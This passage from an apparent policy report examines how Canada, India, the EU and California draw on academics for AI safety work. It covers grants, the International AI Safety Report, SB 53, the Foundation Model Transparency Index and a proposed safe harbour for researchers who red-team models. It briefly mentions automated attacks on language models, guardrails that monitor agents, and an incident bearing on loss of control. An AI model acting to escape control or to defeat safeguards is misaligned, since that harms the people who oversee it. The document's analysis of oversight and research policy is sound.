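Machine unlearning shows how such a project could help a government. Suppose a hospital discovers that a chatbot was trained on a patient's private records. The developer could remove the records and train the model again, but this may be expensive. An unlearning method instead adjusts the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on them. Checking that the method worked is hard, since a model that refuses to answer one question about the patient may still reveal the information when asked another. A regulator would need a reliable test before it could accept a company's claim to have deleted someone's data.

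A Canadian Catalyst Grant funds overlapping work by Mijung Park of the University of British Columbia, who is working on ways to remove problematic data from image-generating models, which can memorise private information. The overlap is not very wasteful, because the teams' methods may differ and each team can test the other's. But someone will have to arrange that exchange, because the grants alone won't produce it.

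IndiaAI opened a second call for proposals on 10 December 2024. It received more than 400 from academic institutions, start-ups, research organisations and civil society, and a committee with members from several sectors provided technical expertise to help assess them (Press Information Bureau (2025)). The government chose five, including work on testing the resilience of AI systems and auditing them for bias.

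Only about one proposal in 80 succeeded, compared with about one in 13 in Britain's Alignment Project. This suggests that India has far more people willing to work on AI safety than it has projects for them. If each team spent just a week on its proposal, the teams together spent almost eight years of working time competing for five places.

The strongest argument for the Indian projects is their subject matter. The government wants research that uses Indian datasets and reflects the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity. A US-written test of hiring software might check whether it treats Black and white applicants equally but miss bias against surnames associated with lower castes. Foreign institutes are unlikely to write a test for caste bias in India, and Indian universities have the knowledge and the languages to do it well.

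The official description of the institute has changed little since its launch. In March 2026, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) still described the hub-and-spoke model as the institute's way of connecting academics, start-ups, industry and officials, and said that tools and frameworks were under development.

### Whether small grants add up to advice

Some of the questions governments ask AI safety institutes are about policy, such as what proof a hospital should require before letting a chatbot talk to patients. Others are urgent and concern one model, such as whether a system released last week can break into government computers. Small university grants suit the policy questions better, because a professor can spend a year on one and the answer will still be useful.

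In March 2026, for example, CIFAR announced a grant for a project on how a government could certify AI for particular professional roles. Jesse Perla and Kevin Leyton-Brown of the University of British Columbia, with their colleague Serena Wang, are using economics and computer science to study the question. In June, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada promised a "Canada Trusted AI Certification program" in its national AI strategy, to help people identify trustworthy products. The grant probably did not cause the promise, since the research had barely started, but officials designing the programme could use the project's results if they arrived in time.

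Someone in government has to read the results, compare them with other evidence and turn them into a recommendation. Canada's institute has the right structure for this, with an office in the ministry and government scientists at the National Research Council. Public evidence of how well it works is limited. Global News' *In his first year as AI minister, what has Evan Solomon accomplished?* lists the institute among the bodies that guide policymakers but gives no example of advice they followed.

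The institute's first blog post, in July 2026, covered what information people should share when they evaluate an AI system (Canadian AI Safety Institute's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*). This guidance is useful to universities because their results are hard to combine if every team reports its tests differently. But it appeared 20 months after the institute opened, when the first Catalyst Grants had been running for about a year, and it would have helped more if the teams had received it at the start.

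CIFAR's year-end review also highlights a Vector Institute study of the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models. A government department could use such a comparison directly when buying an AI system. But the results go out of date when companies replace the models, so the government would have to pay for the study repeatedly, and one-off grants are badly suited to that.

Canada also plans to put a large sum into a single organisation. In September 2026 it and Germany announced up to C$300 million for Yoshua Bengio's non-profit to develop its Scientist AI and the computing infrastructure for it (LawZero (2026)). The AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada's share was C$150 million (Global News, *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says* (2026)). That is three times the safety institute's original budget and would pay for 1,500 grants the size of the first Catalyst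 Grants.

Bengio also holds one of those grants, C$100,000 from CIFAR to find the hidden reasons behind language models' outputs and eventually build a guardrail that monitors AI agents. LawZero expects Scientist AI to provide guardrails for frontier models as well. The small grant was enough to explore an idea, but the large one is for building a new kind of AI, which needs far more people and computing. The government would lose a lot of money on one approach if Scientist AI failed, whereas it would lose about C$1 million if half of the Catalyst projects failed, and it might still learn something from the others.

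### Working without frontier models

CIFAR has not promised grant holders access to unreleased frontier models in its announcements, but many don't need it. The courts network can collect fake videos made with public tools, and Sevi and Mekik can study persuasion with a chatbot already on sale. Gauthier Gidel of the Université de Montréal, who is developing automatic attacks on language models, can try them first on open models that anyone may download. Researchers can also study most of the Indian themes with open models, and a university can test a public product for caste bias or poor Hindi without a company's help.

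The lack of access matters more when a government wants a warning before release. An academic who buys an ordinary account gets a model at the same time as everyone else, so she can report problems to officials only after the launch. The company may also change the model halfway through her experiment.

Canada has begun to seek better access to AI models for its institute. It signed a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian AI company, to collaborate on research and testing, but the memorandum does not provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In the June strategy, the government promised another C$50 million to expand the institute, including its evaluations of models. It also said it would work with frontier companies to protect Canadians from cyberattacks and other security threats.

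Canada's agreement with Britain in October 2026 may help sooner. The two countries' institutes will exchange information on frontier capabilities and risks, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026)). They will share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Academics without a security clearance would be unlikely to see those reports. The Canadian government could therefore become better informed about frontier models without the universities it funds learning much more.

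### When ministers change

Canada has already kept its arrangement through one change of minister and of priorities. The institute opened under Justin Trudeau, whose suspension of Parliament in January 2025 stopped a bill that would have regulated AI. Solomon became AI minister in May under the new prime minister, Mark Carney. Solomon urged companies to adopt AI quickly and decided not to revive the bill, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. But he kept the institute, and CIFAR announced its first grants in June.

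Solomon praised those grants for developing "homegrown talent" and a more productive economy, which may explain part of their appeal. They cost little, went to universities in several provinces and suited a minister who wanted more AI as well as one who wanted safer AI. The bill needed a vote in Parliament, whereas CIFAR already had an agreement with the department. However, Carney and Trudeau belong to the same party, so this was a mild test.

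A less friendly minister could weaken the programme in several ways. Federal funding agreements in Canada depend on Parliament continuing to approve the money. The Catalyst Grants last only a year, so the minister could let them expire rather than cancel them. Uncertainty can do some of the same damage. A year after Solomon's appointment, while the new strategy was still overdue, several AI researchers and industry leaders told Global News that it was becoming difficult to plan long-term.

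India's projects have less protection because there is no outside funder between the ministry and the universities. A new minister could tell IndiaAI to change the subjects of the next call. Completed work would be safer, because other researchers could keep using a published unlearning method or bias test after the funding stopped.

Events can also change priorities faster than elections do. In December 2026 Solomon gave the Canadian institute C$2 million for cybersecurity research, days after the government disclosed an attack on its systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations (Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026)). That is nearly as much as all of CIFAR's safety awards in 2025. The money addresses a gap in the programme, since none of its first 20 projects was mainly about cyberattacks. But the government gave it to the institute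 rather than to CIFAR, so it may go to federal scientists and not to universities.

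## Academics who draft policy: an international report, the EU code and a California report

Canada and India pay academics to study particular questions and leave officials to turn the answers into policy. In three other cases, academics wrote the policy document: an international report on the risks of AI, the European Union's code of practice for companies that build general-purpose models, and a report that led to a Californian law. The academics wrote with considerable freedom, but politicians and officials decided what to do with the finished text. In California, legislators adopted some of the academics' sentences almost word for word, but removed the mention of independent evaluation from one of them.

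### How the International AI Safety Report deals with objections

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 started the *International AI Safety Report* to give policymakers a shared scientific account of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal chairs it. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026, in time for a summit in India.

More than 30 people wrote it, most of them at universities, research institutes or think tanks. They first sent early drafts to specialists in each subject, and then sent a combined draft to three groups:

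- an advisory panel of experts, whom more than 30 countries and international organisations had nominated;
- senior advisers, mostly professors, including the economist Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua;
- representatives of civil society and of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate", so a government or company could object to a sentence but could not veto it. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text. At the United Nations' climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. That process is slow and can weaken the wording, but a government can't easily disown a sentence it has approved. Bengio's team has more freedom in what it writes, but governments can more easily ignore the result. China and India have nominees on the report's panel,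 but the United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based, does not.

The international report describes disagreements among experts without settling them. On jobs, for example, it says that some economists expect new work to replace the work AI takes over, while others think employment and wages could fall significantly. The early evidence shows no effect on total employment but some signs of weaker demand for junior workers in occupations such as writing. On future progress, the report presents four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. This is honest, but a minister can't tell from it how many contributors hold each view.

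The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis of a Californian bill on frontier models, includes a passage from the first edition of the series. The passage describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act on thin evidence may choose measures that prove useless, while those that wait may act too late. The committee went on to strengthen the bill, but the bill's opponents could have quoted the part about acting too early. Bengio and his colleagues make no policy recommendations, which helps them keep the trust of governments that disagree with each other but also lets each side quote only the parts that support its position.

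The most serious objection to the second edition is probably that its scope is narrower. The first edition also covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. The second concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable systems, such as help with biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues defend the change by arguing that careful analysis is most useful where the science is most uncertain, and that other bodies, including a new United Nations panel, cover the broader questions. This division of labour is sensible if ministers read both, but a minister who reads only this report could conclude that a biased hiring system, which may already be keeping people out of jobs, matters less than a weapon nobody has built yet.

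An annual report also goes out of date quickly. The international report drew on research published before December 2025 and concluded that existing AI systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, which it defined as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 does not obviously meet that definition, but it makes the conclusion look less certain.

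Staff from Britain's AI Security Institute and from Mila in Montreal run the report's secretariat, and the British Crown owns the copyright. Bengio, the chair, also founded LawZero, a non-profit that Canada and Germany have promised up to C$300 million, so he has some interest in governments taking the risks seriously. He discloses the connection, and with over 100 experts involved he would find it hard to slant the text unnoticed, but a chair without such a large grant would be easier to defend.

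### Who wrote the European code

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose models. The code of practice, which came out on 10 July 2025, gives them a practical way to meet those duties. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The Commission's AI Office selected and appointed the people who led the drafting, as the European Commission explained when the work began. They ran four working groups:

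| Working group | Chairs |
|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert |
| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald |
| Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio |
| Internal risk management | Marietje Schaake |

Peukert is a copyright scholar, and Oliver works on human-centric AI at the ELLIS Alicante Foundation, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Schaake is a former member of the European Parliament. The vice-chairs included Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Céline Castets-Renard in the copyright group.

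The group needed both a legal and a technical chair to deal with copyright. Suppose a newspaper puts a notice on its website refusing to let AI companies train models on its articles. A lawyer can judge whether the notice is legally valid, and a computer scientist knows whether the software that collects the articles can read it. A code written without both kinds of expertise might impose a duty that no company could carry out, or let companies ignore a valid refusal.

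The code has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright apply to every general-purpose model. The third, on safety and security, applies only to models that pose a systemic risk. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Companies with such models have to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

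### Three drafts in five months

The experts worked quickly. They started drafting in October 2024 and published the first draft the next month, with comments due by 28 November. They had so little time between receiving those comments and publishing the second draft that they mainly clarified the text, added detail and worked on keeping the duties proportionate. Comments on the second draft were due by 15 January 2025. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), published in March, set a deadline of 30 March.

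The participants and observers included companies, academics, copyright holders, civil society organisations and representatives of the member states. They could object in writing or in their working group's meetings, while anyone who had not joined had no comparable right to comment. If each of the 1,000 participants had raised five points on a draft, the 13 experts would have had 5,000 to consider within a few weeks. A body that consults this widely cannot answer everyone, so participants had to trust the chairs' judgment about which comments mattered.

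AI companies had an additional way to reach the chairs. When the European Commission published the third draft, it said the text reflected views from the working groups and from separate workshops for providers, the companies that build the models. Such workshops make sense because these companies know best whether a proposed test would work on their own systems. But copyright holders and civil society groups would naturally worry about what the companies asked for there. The AI Office could have reduced that worry by publishing a list of the changes each workshop led to.

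The clearest public sign of pressure from companies concerns the timetable. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that technology businesses had asked the Commission to delay enforcement of the act, and that the Commission refused. The code was due in May but came out two months late, 23 days before the duties it explains took effect on 2 August. Companies therefore had little time to study it before deciding whether to sign. None of this shows that companies persuaded the academics to weaken the text.

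The code is voluntary, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, companies that don't follow it must prove in some other way that they comply with the act, which may take more time and effort. This gives companies a strong reason to follow the code. The academics who drafted it therefore had more power than most advisers, because the code could become the normal way to comply with the act.

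They could not put the code into effect themselves. When they delivered it, the Commission and the member states still had to decide whether to endorse it. Elected politicians had a say too, but a weaker one. Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, who led the European Parliament's working group on the act, welcomed the finished code as timely and practical, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

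### Scientists who can alert the Commission

The AI Act also gives independent experts a continuing role. Its threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a model below the threshold today may be able to do what only a much larger one could two years ago.

The act therefore creates a scientific panel that can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model that is below the threshold but may still pose a systemic risk. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) describe this power as one of the ways European law can keep up with science. The Commission can also consider other evidence, such as the model's size, its results on capability tests, and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business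 users.

For example, suppose a university laboratory finds that a model trained with half the threshold amount of computing is unusually good at designing dangerous viruses. The panel could examine the finding and alert the Commission, which would then consider whether to treat the model as a systemic risk. If it did, the developer would come under the stricter safety duties.

The panel's members can warn of a danger but cannot order a company to do anything. This limit suits academics fairly well, because they are qualified to judge whether a model is dangerous, but a decision to impose costs on a company should be made by a public body that has to defend it in court. The panel's warnings will be more useful if its members can test models themselves, since a scientist who relies on a company's results will usually learn about a danger after the company does.

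### A report to follow a veto

The California report originated in Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the most powerful AI models, in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down and submit to outside audits. It would also have created a state board to oversee them. Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules that drew on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading.

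He asked three people to prepare one: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In June 2025 the Office of the Governor of California (2025) introduced them as leading experts on AI and policy. Li had lobbied against Wiener's bill, SB 1047, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. MultiState, which tracks legislation, was surprised at how closely the draft report's principles followed the final version of the bill. This makes the principles more convincing, since at least one of the report's leaders had no obvious wish to revive SB 1047.

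Colleagues at the three institutions did much of the writing, in a personal capacity. They published a draft in March 2025, after 24 named reviewers had read it. The reviewers included Bengio and at least eight people who worked at law schools. The writers then invited comments through an online form and received more than 60. Academics, businesses and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them.

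In response to the comments and later events, Bommasani and colleagues added new evidence of danger, including the finding that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. They acknowledged that the US Constitution limits how far a state can force companies to disclose information, and they strengthened their criticism of rules based only on the computing used in training. They also clarified that their proposed "safe harbour", a promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith, was for outside researchers and not for AI companies.

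The writers did not accept every comment. Some respondents thought it unfair to compare AI companies with tobacco and oil companies, which had hidden evidence of harm, because AI companies publish safety reports voluntarily. The writers kept both comparisons but stated that they did not mean to suggest AI companies had the same motives. They summarised the comments without naming anyone, as they had promised on their form. This may have encouraged people to be frank, but outsiders can't trace most of the changes to a particular company or campaign group.

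The California report set out principles under the motto "trust but verify" and took no position on any bill. Under these principles, companies should tell the public more about how they make models safe, independent reviewers should be able to check those claims, and the state should find out when something goes wrong.

### How much of SB 53 came from the academics

Wiener already had a new bill, SB 53, before the legislature. On 9 July 2025, three weeks after the final report, he announced amendments that would add the report's recommendations to the bill, according to Encode AI (2025), one of its sponsors. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. The table compares the law with the report's main recommendations.

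| What the academics recommended | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Public information about safety, security and testing | Large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new model |
| More public information about training data and how people use models | Nothing further |
| Independent assessment of risks | Large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Legal protection for outside researchers | Nothing |
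| Protection for whistleblowers, perhaps including contractors | Protection for employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Compulsory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users | Developers report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and the public can also report them |
| Thresholds that don't rely on computing alone | Computing used in training, and annual revenue for the heavier duties |

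The wording of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) proves the working group's influence, which similar ideas alone would not. The legislators state that the working group recommended "sound principles for policy", and they repeat several of those principles. One sentence, about aligning incentives to protect consumers and recognise good safety practices, is identical to the start of the fourth principle in the academics' summary.

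A less obvious borrowing concerns thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues suggested three practical questions about any threshold: how early a developer can know that it applies, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. The law tells the state's Department of Technology to consider the same three points every year when it recommends whether to change the definitions. The three together very probably came from the report, though legislators might have thought of one of them independently.

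Other parts of the law are older. Wiener's vetoed bill already contained safety protocols, outside audits and a plan for public computing, so he did not need Stanford and Berkeley to suggest them. The academics may have helped more by making a smaller version acceptable to Governor Newsom. He had rejected the earlier bill for lack of empirical analysis, and he would have found it awkward to reject one that followed the analysis he had asked for. This is plausible but hard to prove. SB 53 was also much milder than the earlier bill, since it lets companies set their own safety standards and creates no new board, and Newsom might have signed it without any report.

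The legislators also departed from the academics' advice by applying the heavier duties only to developers with revenue of more than $500 million a year. The academics had warned against using ordinary measures of company size, because a small company can build a powerful model, as DeepSeek had shown. The legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and that California might then need another law.

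### How the audit requirement disappeared

Academics have little control once a text reaches the legislature, as the fate of one recommendation in the California report shows. The report's sixth principle lists three ways to make companies more open: whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and sharing information with the public.

In July 2025 the Assembly's privacy committee proposed annual independent audits, saying these would implement the working group's advice on outside assessment. Large developers would have had to hire an auditor to check whether they were following their own safety protocols. The auditor would have sent a summary to the state's attorney general within 30 days (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). The requirement would not have begun until 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow.

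Even this only partly matched the recommendation. The academics valued outside evaluators because they had no commercial ties to the company, but these auditors would have worked for the company they were checking. They would also have checked only whether it kept its promises, so a company with a weak protocol could have passed every audit.

By early September, legislators had removed the audit requirement and narrowed the bill in other ways to meet its opponents' concerns, according to the September version of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Instead of publishing their assessments of models that they used only internally, developers would send a confidential summary to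 the state's Office of Emergency Services.

The legislators also changed the academics' sentence. In the signed law, its list of instruments includes whistleblower protections and public information sharing, but they removed "third-party evaluations" because the bill no longer provided for them.

Adam Billen, who testified for the bill, told legislators that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and others, according to a CalMatters hearing transcript. He thought they brought the bill closer to the working group's advice by requiring smaller developers to publish some basic information about their models, and he was right about that change. But legislators had removed the audits in an earlier round of amendments and did not restore them, so supporters who claimed that the bill enacted the group's recommendations were leaving out an important one. Senator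 Scott Wiener's office made that claim in *What They Are Saying*, a press release issued after the vote.

SB 53 also lacks the safe harbour for researchers that the academics had recommended, which is just as important to universities. They recommended it because some companies' terms of service forbid the kind of testing that finds safety flaws. A professor in California who tests a model without permission still risks losing her account or being sued.

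### A public computing service, perhaps at the University of California

SB 53 also sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a publicly owned cloud computing service for research. CalCompute could give academics an alternative to computing donated by a company such as Nvidia.

This part of the law did not come from the June report. The California Legislature had included almost the same plan in the 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed, with the same description of AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The report mentions public computing only when it summarises comments on subjects outside its remit.

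The group must make reasonable efforts to establish CalCompute within the University of California "to the extent possible", which gives the university a strong claim to run the service but doesn't guarantee it. Four of the group's 14 members represent the University of California, other academic research institutions and the national laboratories, and the state's secretary of government operations chooses them. Trade unions have three seats, consumer advocates and other public interest groups have three, and technical experts have four. Members receive only their expenses.

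They must produce a plan by 1 January 2027 covering what CalCompute would cost, who would govern it and how it would choose which projects to support. The group then dissolves. The arrangement depended on the legislature funding it, and the law provides no money for building the service itself. When Newsom signed the bill, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) presented CalCompute as one of the bill's main benefits, although the state had committed only to a plan at that point.

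If the University of California runs the service, it can accept private donations for it. AI companies would be obvious donors, so, as with Nvidia's pledge in Britain, the planners would be wise to let a committee that excludes donors choose the projects.

### A small group without a mandate

The three documents are less independent than they appear, because several people worked on more than one. Bommasani was a lead writer of the Californian report, a vice-chair for the European code and one of the writers of the international report. Bengio chaired the international report and one of the European working groups, and reviewed the Californian draft. Schaake advised on the international report and chaired a European working group. Anka Reuel of Stanford was a vice-chair for the European code and a writer of the Californian report. The Californian writers also took most of their account of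 AI's capabilities and risks from the first international report.

Some of this overlap is useful, because companies that operate in both places benefit from rules based on the same ideas, and someone who has seen an approach fail in the EU can warn legislators in California. Few people know both the technology and the law well enough to draft such texts, so the same people will keep drafting them. But a legislator who finds three expert documents in agreement may treat them as three independent opinions, even though some of the same people wrote them. If those people share a blind spot, it will probably appear in all three. Governments could lower that risk by appointing a few reviewers who had worked on none of the earlier documents, and by including some who expect to disagree.

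None of these people were elected either. A governor picked the leaders in California and officials picked them in Europe, and citizens who disliked the result could not vote them out. This matters little when academics describe evidence, because other scientists can correct them, but it matters more when they decide how much risk the public should accept or how much a safety rule may cost a company, because expertise in computing or law doesn't settle those questions. Bengio's team and the Californian group limited the problem by declining to endorse particular laws. The European chairs could not avoid it, because every measure in their code burdened someone, so they most needed elected politicians to check their work.

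Politicians were therefore entitled to change what the academics wrote. California's legislators faced objections from industry and needed the governor's signature, and a law without audits may well be better than a second veto. The academics' best protection was that they had already published their own version, so anyone can compare the two texts, see where the legislature removed independent evaluation, and ask their representative why.

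## University scrutiny without a government agreement

Academics can examine AI companies without an invitation from a governor or a contract with a national institute. They choose their own questions and, unlike members of the American consortium, don't have to hold back a paper until NIST publishes. But they have no official access, so they must work from what companies disclose and what an ordinary customer can see. Many have also taken money from the industry they study.

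### How the transparency index works

The best-known work of this kind is probably the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much AI companies tell the public about their main models. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many uses. Researchers at Stanford started the index with colleagues at MIT and Princeton. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) scored ten companies, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13.

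The team divides transparency into 100 questions, which it calls indicators. Each has a name, a short definition, notes on what a company must disclose to satisfy it, and an example of a good answer. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model (such as data and computing), 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use and effects after release. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies.

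The total score is a poor guide to safety because every indicator counts equally. All 13 companies got a point for publishing their terms of use, but only four got one for evaluating the model's risks before release and publishing the results with the model, which matters far more to anyone worried about dangerous models.

For the 2025 edition, the team asked 23 companies to answer all the questions in writing, and seven did. It wrote reports on six others from public documents, using an AI agent to help search for them. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions, and settled the other 138 by discussion. The companies then saw their scores and could reply. On average they clarified or corrected 19 answers and gained almost 10 points, nearly a quarter of the final average. A company that ignored the team's emails could therefore score much lower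 than one with similar practices that replied.

### How IBM earned a point

The "model cost" indicator is a question about what the company spent on building its model. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, with $4 million going to data processing and $2 million each to finding good training settings, the final pre-training run, and post-training with its experiments. The scorers had to decide only whether IBM had answered the question, and they gave it the point. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, also got a point for disclosing a cost of $7 million to $8 million. None of the other 11 companies gave a figure.

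Developers earn the point by publishing a number, and the scoring method includes no audit of its accuracy. IBM also revealed less than some competitors would have. Granite 3 8B is a small model, whereas Bommasani and colleagues put the cost of the most capable systems, such as GPT-4, in the hundreds of millions of dollars as early as 2023.

Other scoring decisions need more judgment. One indicator covers how a company acquires its training data. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI listed public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. OpenAI scored zero on this indicator, presumably because the two scorers found the answer too general, though another pair might have scored it higher.

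### Have companies become more secretive?

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. IBM came top in 2025 with 95, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14. Six companies have been in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
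| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |

Wan and colleagues also give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 in one passage, but only the scores in the table fit their published average.

The 17-point fall in the average exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour, because the team rewrote the test. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 are new and only nine have stayed the same since 2023. The team also made several of the old ones stricter. For example, a company could previously get a point for describing its model's abilities very broadly, but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

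The better evidence of growing secrecy is that companies now withhold information they used to publish. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither company disclosed this information in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30% in a year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

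The companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others. Part of the gap comes from the method, since a company can reveal things in its report that no outsider could have found. But some of it seems to reflect a real difference in openness, because these companies also scored higher, by 4.6 points to 3.5, on the six indicators that depend on something a company must already have released, such as its terms of use.

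### What companies object to

Companies have disputed the index from the start, and eight of the first ten contested some of their scores. In 2025, ten of the 23 companies that the team approached were not included in the index. One said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third thought this kind of transparency was unsuitable for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all do.

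The more serious objection is that disclosure helps competitors and attackers. Anthropic said it withheld information on 27 indicators to protect its intellectual property. Google argued that if it published how much computing it used, others could combine that figure with other details to work out how it builds its models. It also said that details of its training data could help someone poison the data.

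These reasons are plausible for a model's design, but less so for some other subjects. Anthropic and Google disclosed enough about how they protect their models from theft to get that point, although one might expect security to be the hardest subject to discuss in public. Google also said that the industry had no standard way to report environmental effects. The lack of a standard does make companies harder to compare, but IBM and Writer still published their energy and water use.

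### Whether governments have used the index

Wan and colleagues, who produce the index, say that policymakers drew on its first edition for the transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act and for a bill in the US Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act. The team also aligned its 2025 questions on training data with a European template, so some of the influence ran the other way. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, helped write the European code of practice, so it would be hard to separate the index's effect from his own.

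The AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and Wan and colleagues expected the requirement to raise scores from 2026. The early evidence was discouraging. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) assessed the five summaries that could be found, mostly from open-source developers. Four passed, and the one for Microsoft's Phi model failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries. However, the assessment dates from March 2026, five months before penalties under the act were due to begin.

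### A safe harbour for people who test models

Researchers have to test a model to find faults that the company has not described, and this testing can get them into trouble. A group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT, who also works on the index, proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024).

Testing a model's safeguards looks much like trying to misuse the model. In its documentation for GPT-4, OpenAI described automated systems that detect users who repeatedly ask for forbidden content, with penalties ranging from a warning to a ban. A professor who wants to know whether a chatbot will help a stalker may have to send it hundreds of such requests. She could lose her account halfway through the study, and the company could take legal action against her for breaking its terms of service. Longpre and his colleagues report that some researchers avoid testing models,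 or publishing what they find, for these reasons. The harm is hard to measure because there is usually no record of the studies that researchers were afraid to start.

Longpre's group asked the major developers for a legal commitment to protect good-faith safety research from reprisals and a technical commitment to protect researchers' accounts from suspension. Some companies run programmes that give selected researchers access, but the group considered these a poor substitute because they represent too few communities, are underfunded and are not independent of the company's interests.

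The obvious objection is that criminals could claim to be researchers. A company could reduce this risk by requiring testers to register in advance and report what they find, and a university could vouch for its own staff. That would leave out independent researchers, who have found many software flaws, unless somebody vouched for them too.

In 2025 Longpre and a larger group extended the proposal to flaw reporting. They asked for a standard report form, company programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect the people who report them, and a shared system for passing a report to everyone affected. FLARE-AI, the website Carnegie Mellon staff helped build, now meets part of this request, but it cannot stop a company from suing someone who reports a flaw.

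Companies have responded unevenly. Since 2025 the transparency index has included an indicator on whether a developer discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith testers. Judging by the scores for that group of indicators, IBM appears to disclose its policy, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI do not. A company could earn the point even if its policy gave testers no protection. Legislators have done little to protect testers either, and California left a safe harbour out of its law on frontier models.

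### Industry money and academic findings

Outside scrutiny is worth more if the academics are independent of the companies, but many have had ties to them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Abdalla and Abdalla, which found that a large majority of the computer science academics it examined had at some point received money or awards from large technology companies or worked for them. That finding is now old, and "at some point" would include both a professor who had a summer job at Google as a student and one whose whole laboratory depends on the company.

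A narrower measure is the share of papers that companies fund. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) found that the industry-funded share of AI papers grew from less than 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020. The funded papers' citation impact grew, and they tended to cite recent work and other funded papers. This suggests that companies may help decide which subjects the field considers important. But the study measures citations, so it can't establish whether the funding changed anyone's conclusions, and its 2020 figure predates ChatGPT.

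The evidence that funding is associated with favourable findings comes mostly from other fields. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a paper on language technology research, cites a review of nutrition studies. In that review, studies fully funded by industry were seven times as likely as those without industry money to reach a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion. Medical research funded by drug companies shows a similar pattern.

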